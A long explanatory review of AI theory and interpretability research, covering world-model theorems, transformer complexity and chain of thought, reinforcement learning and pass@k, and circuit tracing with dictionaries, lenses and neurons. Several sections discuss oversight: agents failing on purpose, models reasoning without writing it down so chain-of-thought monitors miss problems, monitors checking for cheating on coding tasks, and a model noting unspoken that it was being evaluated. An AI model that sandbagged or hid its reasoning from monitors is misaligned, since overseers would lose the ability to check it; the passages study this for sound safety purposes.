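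The orbit network takes no actions, but it predicts the next state extremely well, which is all that a world model in the theorem has to do. It could make that prediction by fitting an ellipse or by calculating a force, and either would satisfy the theorem. The network would need something like Newton's law only if its tasks included paths that an ellipse fits badly, such as that of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit. Similarly, an earlier theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that agents which keep performing well when the environment itself changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

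In a 2025 paper, however, Vafa and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the wrong boards the networks produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. An ideal predictor would have to distinguish between such boards, since they lead to different legal moves later. The networks may not have been close enough to ideal, or they may have stored the full board in a form that fine-tuning on a few examples did not pick up.

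### What an overseer could infer

Suppose an overseer must assess another company's agent and can question it but not see its weights. If the agent does well on varied goals with many steps, including after disruptions, the overseer can infer that it has predictive knowledge of the environment. The overseer can also extract some of this knowledge by offering the agent choices like those about the door. Probes, by contrast, need access to activations, and researchers must refit them for each new model.

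Checking that the agent qualifies is difficult because δ compares it with the best possible agent. A success rate of 95% is enough to show that δ is at most 0.05. But even a perfect agent succeeds little more than half the time on the most informative either-or goals, so the overseer may already need to understand the environment to estimate δ. The number of goals to test also grows quickly. The full set has about 200,000 goals for 20 states, five actions and n = 100, and the real world has far more states.

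Poor performance does not show that the agent lacks a model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might know how its environment works but plan badly, and an agent that failed on purpose would look the same. The method assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it is given. If it is, and its choices are consistent with its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs even when they are false. This could help an overseer find where a capable agent misunderstands its surroundings.

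Of the four tests for an explanation, these theorems do best on transfer, since they apply to any design that meets their assumptions. Nayebi also proves that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same bets and remember only the distinctions those bets require, each one's memory states correspond exactly to the other's. The correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, though, and an overseer can't use it to identify which activations to change. Richens and colleagues likewise prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. An agent might never use that model to plan, and the proof doesn't show where in the network to look for it.

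## Where reasoning ability comes from: written-out steps and reinforcement learning

Researchers use the theorems about world models to infer what a system must contain from what it can do. They can also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to infer from a transformer's architecture which problems it can't solve. The complexity results help explain why language models do better at mathematics and programming when they write out their steps. How a model learns to write useful steps is a separate question, and researchers disagree about how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning.

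### What one pass cannot do

A transformer with 28 layers performs 28 rounds of computation before it predicts a token, whether the question involves ten numbers or ten thousand. A longer input has more positions, but each layer processes them all at the same time. This parallel processing works well for problems that split into many small jobs, such as finding the largest number in a list, but badly for problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

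Shuffling is a simple example. Five objects start in the order A B C D E. The shuffle "3 1 2 4 5" moves the third object to first place, the first to second place and the second to third, and leaves the other two alone. The task is to find which object is in first place after a list of shuffles:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | B A C E D |
| 3 1 2 4 5 | C B A E D |
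| 1 5 3 2 4 | C D A B E |
| 4 2 1 3 5 | B D C A E |

The answer is B. Someone who writes down the order after each shuffle can work out each new order from just the last line and the next shuffle. A model that has to answer immediately must work out the combined effect of all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers.

A network can save time by combining neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combining the results in the same way until one shuffle is left. A thousand shuffles then take ten rounds instead of a thousand. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the network's number of layers is fixed. Modular addition avoids this problem because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network can add them all at once. Mathematicians also know how to combine shuffles of up to four objects in a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has found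 a way to do this for five objects, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Essentially all known results put transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The shuffling problem is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

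*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a stricter limit for transformers that round every intermediate result to a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. Such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates, so they can't tell whether a long enough string of bits has an odd number of ones.

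All these limits concern inputs that grow without bound. A model with a hundred layers might still combine thirty shuffles in a single pass, and the theorems don't give the input length at which a particular model would fail.

### What the written steps add

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. A result that took all the layers to compute is then available to the first layer, and the model can build on it.

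Li and colleagues showed how much writing out steps adds by turning circuits into chains of thought. For example, a circuit might compute "x₂ and not x₁" from two bits. The model writes the value of one gate per token, first the NOT and then the AND. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it writes 1 and then 1. The vector for each position stores the next gate's type and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the MLP computes the gate's value. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore simulate any circuit of T gates in about T steps.

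This construction allows a different transformer for every input length, with the circuit stored in its position vectors. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single transformer for all lengths. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer can't erase tokens, so it writes a log of the machine's moves. To read a cell of the tape, it has to find the machine's last visit to that cell in the log.

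Finding the right entry is awkward because attention computes averages, not totals. If the moves so far add up to cell 3, their average is 0.3 after 10 steps but 0.12 after 25. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with layer normalisation, a rescaling operation that transformers already contain. They apply it to the four numbers (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), where x is the cell and i the number of steps, and the result depends only on x. The attention score between the vectors for cells q and k is then:

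(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 only when q = k, but cells 30 and 31 score 0.9999994, so attention has to be extremely sharp to tell them apart. Merrill and Sabharwal assume this sharpness: each head attends only to the tokens with exactly the highest score. They also let the numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text and slightly change the standard architecture.

What a transformer can do then depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n:

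| Number of steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more, and no concrete problem is known to benefit |
| about n | anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the shuffles |
| about n² | whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| any power of n | exactly the problems in P |

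P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the input length, n. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. These results describe what is possible in principle, but for an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means a chain of about a million tokens.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects and three other tasks. Some networks had to answer at once, and others learned to write out the intermediate results. A third group received the intermediate results as extra labels during training but could not read them back while working out the answer. This group served as a control because written steps also give a network more information to learn from.

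Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly around 20%, the level expected from guessing among five numbers. Networks that wrote the steps did the task well. On another serial task, repeatedly squaring a number, even a one-layer network succeeded once it could write its steps. Shallow networks in the control group could do modular addition on lists of reasonable length, as the theory predicts for a task that doesn't need serial steps.

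The theory also explains why, in earlier work by Wei and others, models did no better when they wrote a row of dots before answering. The dots give the model extra passes, but they don't carry any results from one pass to the next.

This explanation of reasoning transfers well, because the limits apply to every transformer that meets the assumptions. Its coverage is much poorer, and it doesn't explain how a language model learns which steps to write. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and in the experiments the researchers designed the chains themselves.

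### Counting attempts

Developers train this skill largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Afterwards, models solve many more problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes a model more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining.

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

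pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

Suppose that a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, solves half the problems in a benchmark 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average scores would be:

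| k | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it has lost half the problems altogether.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. The trained models did better than the base models at small k but worse at large k. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. The base models also gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce those solutions before training. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

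High values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is, because more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the successful solutions to check the reasoning. Lucky guesses are a much smaller problem in programming, where the code has to pass tests.

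The choice of k is harder to defend. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof. The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. If a capability is something a model can do reliably, a 2% success rate doesn't count as one, and raising it to 90% creates a capability even if the base model could already produce every step. But a 2% success rate may be enough for someone who can check answers automatically, for example in Lean.

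### How much pretraining has to supply

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model outperformed the starting model at large k as well, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to pretraining alone.

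Both results make sense if reinforcement learning can amplify only what a model already does occasionally. Suppose the model attempts each problem 16 times during training. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 28% of the time, and training can make that kind of solution more likely. If the chance is 0.01%, at least one succeeds only 0.16% of the time.

Rare successes are also slow to grow once they occur. In the simplest case, one adjustable number z sets the chance of success through p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and following the gradient of the average score gives:

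dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

p takes about 57 units of time to reach 50% if it starts at 2%, and about 10,000 if it starts at 0.01%. A short training run would therefore improve performance on the first problem but appear to do nothing for the second. Similarly, a linear network learns strong patterns long before weak ones. Training on somewhat easier problems could reduce the time needed if the skills carry over.

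*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the use of such a curriculum. According to its full title, reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model, which is the question Yue and colleagues raise in the title of their paper.

Outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard for them to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training models from scratch on artificial reasoning tasks they had built. They could then vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

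One study found that reinforcement learning produced real gains, even at 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach. Skills carried over to unfamiliar settings only if the model had seen at least a little of those settings in pretraining. Under a fixed computing budget, models did better when part of the budget went to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses data closer to the final tasks. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, these models scored 10.8% higher than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

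In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues identified some of what pretraining has to supply. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two open models of similar size, one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results, go back after a mistake, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did these things.

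They then fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of these habits, after which reinforcement learning worked about as well on it as it had on Qwen. This held even when the examples led to wrong answers, so the habits mattered more than correct solutions. The experiment is better evidence for the role of these habits than the comparison between model families, which differ in many other ways. It also gives developers a practical way to influence what reinforcement learning achieves, though Countdown is a narrow test.

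### Models that prove new theorems

The strongest models can now solve problems much harder than those in these benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model released in September 2026. It reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

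Nobody outside these companies can repeat the pass@k comparison on such models, because it requires access to the base model. The model can't have remembered complete solutions to the open problems from its pretraining text, but its success on them doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught it new kinds of step or made it better at choosing and combining familiar ones.

For long proofs, this distinction may have little practical importance. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. The whole proof would succeed about 7 times in 10 billion attempts, so a billion attempts would give about an even chance of finding it. If training raises the accuracy to 99% per step, the proof succeeds 13% of the time, and 16 attempts are enough to find it nine times out of ten. Real errors are not independent, and models can go back and correct them, but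 the chance of success still falls in a similar way as proofs get longer. Reinforcement learning that only makes existing steps more reliable could therefore produce proofs that nobody could in practice have sampled from the base model.

The studies by Yue and Zhang and their colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they gave models at most about a thousand attempts at much shorter problems. Their results are better evidence about what training builds on than about how much it can achieve.

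### What the written reasoning leaves out

When a model solves a hard problem by writing out its steps, this chain of thought explains how the model did so only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

Complexity theory gives some reason to hope that a model's written steps reveal part of its reasoning. When a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass through the model allows, some intermediate results have to go through the written tokens. But the model doesn't have to write down anything it can compute in a single pass, and the theorems don't require the tokens to be in plain language. The transformers constructed to simulate circuits, for example, write only ones and zeros.

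Models now seem to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. His team worries that people who monitor models by reading their output will miss more problems as a result.

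OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to answer a question about what Astra did. For example, the monitor might have to tell whether a hint in the prompt changed Astra's answer, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many false ones it dismisses.

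Monitors that could see only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes little or nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it remained in two of the tests. One of these used health questions, and information that testers had added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, although the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that information. But Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had a less accurate picture than someone who also read the answer.

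Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions along with instructions for the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Two published examples show how much this depends on the task. In one, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes no written steps, so Astra could have answered without using the description. In the other example, Astra had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters. It did so, but all the formulas and intermediate numbers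 were still readable in the text.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. This fits the theory, since unrelated text, such as a description of a mug, can help with a calculation only if the model encodes intermediate results in it. The finding is reassuring about harmful tasks that require long reasoning. It is less reassuring about harmful tasks that a model can do with little or no reasoning, and Lindsey's report suggests that the number of such tasks is growing.

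OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. One option is to read the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this with an earlier Claude model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but had not written this down.

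## Tracing computations inside a production model

To explain a commercial language model, researchers have to find its units first and then the connections between them, because they can't start from ready-made units like the sines and cosines of modular addition. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic tried to do both for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time.

### More features than neurons

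A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the activations represent, such as "this text is about Texas". A model probably needs far more features than it has neurons, which would prevent researchers from reading each feature from its own neuron. The model can fit the features in through superposition, the overlapping of directions discussed earlier as a possible cause of scaling laws.

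The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120° apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

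Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. When any of them is active, it is the only one about 99% of the time. Features in text probably overlap rarely too, since few passages are about both Texas and protein folding. Larger networks also have much more room for features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

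The drawback is that individual neurons become hard to interpret. In the example, the first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

### Separating the features with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It converts the model's activations h into a longer list f of feature strengths, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

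f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_d, which researchers keep at a fixed length, form the dictionary, and each column is the direction of one feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

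The penalty guarantees some error. If one feature has a true strength of 1, the best value of f is 1 − λ/2, which is too low.

The dictionary may also fail to match the model's own units. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary with the three original directions needs two active features to describe (0.5, 0.87), which incurs a penalty of 2λ. A fourth entry in the direction of (0.5, 0.87) would describe it with one feature and a penalty of λ. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, training will tend to add this entry, even though the network has no separate feature there.

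### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical dictionary feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a computation through an MLP would require accounting for all of them.

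A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a sparse list of features in between. The Anthropic team trained a version with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If each feature could contribute to only one layer, a feature that the model carries through ten layers might appear as a chain of ten separate features.

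The team then analysed one prompt at a time:

1. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model. For the prompt in question, they fixed the attention weights at their values in the original model and added an error term wherever the replacement's numbers were off. With these corrections, the output matched exactly.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. With attention fixed, this is just the feature's strength multiplied by a constant. The results form an attribution graph, whose arrows run from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next tokens.
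3. They removed the features and arrows that had little influence on the answer.
4. They grouped features with similar roles by hand, for example putting several features about Texas together.
5. They turned groups up or down in the original model and checked whether later groups, and the answer, changed as the graph implied.

Suppose that a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and the constant linking it to a Texas feature is 0.5. The arrow between them then has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the Texas feature's total input is 2.5, the Dallas feature supplies 80% of it. But this describes the replacement model, and the original might reach the same answer differently, so the last step is essential.

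### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two cities often appear in the same documents.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activated the Texas group. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital groups together raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin".

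To test the first route, the team took features for other places from other prompts and put them in where the Texas features had been:

| Features put in place of Texas | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention than others. They are still good evidence, because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the specific answer that the graph implied.

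The explanation leaves out at least one important step. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. In the approximate route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 combine to activate features for a sum of about 92. In the other, which deals only with the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

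The two routes together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so if the approximate route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The modular addition network also combined several partial clues, but its clues came from rotations, while the last-digit route looks more like a memorised table.

The team recorded how strongly these features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the features' labels are based on more than a few examples. The last-digit features were also active in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic. One helped the model predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number, which amounts to adding the volume number to a fixed year.

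When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This is another case where a model's account of its reasoning does not match its computation.

### How much the graphs cover

The team reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen these prompts themselves, so the share might be lower for ordinary requests. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even though the prompts were only tens of words long.

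The replacement model is also a rough copy. When the team tested their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model without the error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. If the matches were independent, the two models would produce the same ten tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. The error terms make the outputs match by construction, but they have no interpretation, and some of the influence on an answer can pass through them.

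The method carries over to other models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have collaborated on replicating and extending it. This work is useful, but it doesn't show that two models would answer the Dallas question with the same circuit.

### Doubts about the dictionary

A Google DeepMind team became less enthusiastic about learned dictionaries in 2025 and explained why that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. It now thinks this was a mistake, because it had no way to tell what a smaller error meant for what the tool could do.

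The researchers learned more from testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier using only a few dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because its reasons would be easier to understand. The prediction was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

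Sparse autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that a researcher with a clear question usually does better to build a dataset for it, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their results don't directly test attribution graphs, whose main purpose is discovery, but they do undermine the hope that a dictionary would provide better units for every task.

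### Reading words the model has not written

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, converts the activations at a middle layer of a model into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to output. It does this without learning a dictionary of features.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the model's final vectors would change if a number at the middle layer changed slightly. This table depends on the text, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts. The lens uses the average over a large number of positions, J. It then scores each word in the vocabulary as the model itself would:

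scores = U J h

U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits. Because J is an average, the lens picks up only directions that have a consistent effect. If a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, the lens assigns it an effect of 1. The lens misses a direction that raises the score by 3 in half of them and lowers it by 3 in the others, because the average effect is 0.

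The average also gives equal weight to some positions where the derivatives are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, J++, which sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, J++ was more reliable at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning ("Texas" would be such a step in the Dallas question).

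The lens finds representations that Anthropic calls the J-space. According to Anthropic, the model can use them flexibly. For example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. The lens therefore seems to cover an important part of a model's reasoning, though not its grammar or recall of simple facts.

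### Whether neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on interpreting individual neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in that network's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's architecture and weak tools rather than superposition. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

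The two theories make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is responsible, a network that has too few neurons should pack unrelated features together. Cammarata trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, the neurons instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

Neurons in language models can look arbitrary because of how they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function. The estimate depends on what counts as one function and on how many of the weaker activations are considered.

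It is also compatible with some superposition. In the example with three features and two neurons, the first neuron's positive pole responds only to feature 1, while its negative pole responds to features 2 and 3. The second neuron's positive pole responds only to feature 2 and its negative pole only to feature 3. So three of the four poles respond to only one feature, even though the network has more features than neurons. The estimate also doesn't cover overlapping directions in the residual stream.

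*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested the claim more formally on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

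Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They consider this increase modest, but it may not be, since the gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher was smaller.

That test covered a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there is more to interpret in a larger model even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

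Anthropic has also published work in favour of using neurons to interpret models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", although its activations alone make it look clearly polysemantic. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

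Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read such outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still make sense of them.

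An advantage of neurons over dictionaries is that they need no extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. In a second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

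The evidence makes neurons a reasonable place to start and weakens the argument that researchers must untangle a network before studying it. It does not show that neurons are always the best unit. For the Dallas question, researchers would still have to group whichever neurons represent Texas, just as the Anthropic team had to group its features.

### Explanations of random networks

All these methods, whichever unit they use, risk mistaking chance matches for real findings. Neuroscientists once showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because a scan measures so many locations that some will match the pictures by chance.

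Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned abilities to explain. Other researchers have found that the usual overall scores for sparse autoencoders often don't show whether the features come from learned computation, although some features of trained models clearly do. One possible reason is that random networks preserve structure already present in text.

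Their remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of a network and compare the scores. If B is the number of random networks, then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this on BERT with B = 20. Probes of the trained model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the random networks, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a review contains. For parts of speech, the middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, they probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, and the final layers clearly beat the random baseline.

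The test is coarse with only 20 random networks. The lowest possible value of p is 1/21, or 0.048, which just meets the usual 0.05 threshold. If a single random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. The negative finding for film reviews is therefore weaker than it sounds, especially as the trained network's lead over the random networks grew in the later layers.

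Beating a random network also doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. Méloux and colleagues trace the deeper problem to questions that have more than one correct answer. If a model has two pathways that could each produce its answer, a circuit containing either one alone will pass the usual checks. The Dallas graph may be an example, since it has both a route through Texas and a direct route.

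They therefore want researchers to specify in advance which interventions an explanation should predict, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Researchers should then report the whole range of explanations that fit the data, much as they would report a confidence interval in a clinical trial. By this standard, the swaps in the Dallas experiment are more valuable than an attractive label on a feature because they rule out far more alternative explanations.

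### Why two teams changed course

Even before the debate about neurons, the Google DeepMind team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work, disappointed with the progress that they and others had made. Dictionaries still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Models also compensate when parts are removed, which makes the results of removal experiments hard to interpret. And a modern system may write long chains of thought, call other programs and act over many turns, so a full account of one pass through the network would cover only a fraction of its behaviour.

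The team now starts from a practical problem and chooses a proxy task, a test on current models that shows whether a method helps. They try the simplest methods first. They want results within about ten years, and particularly value results within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

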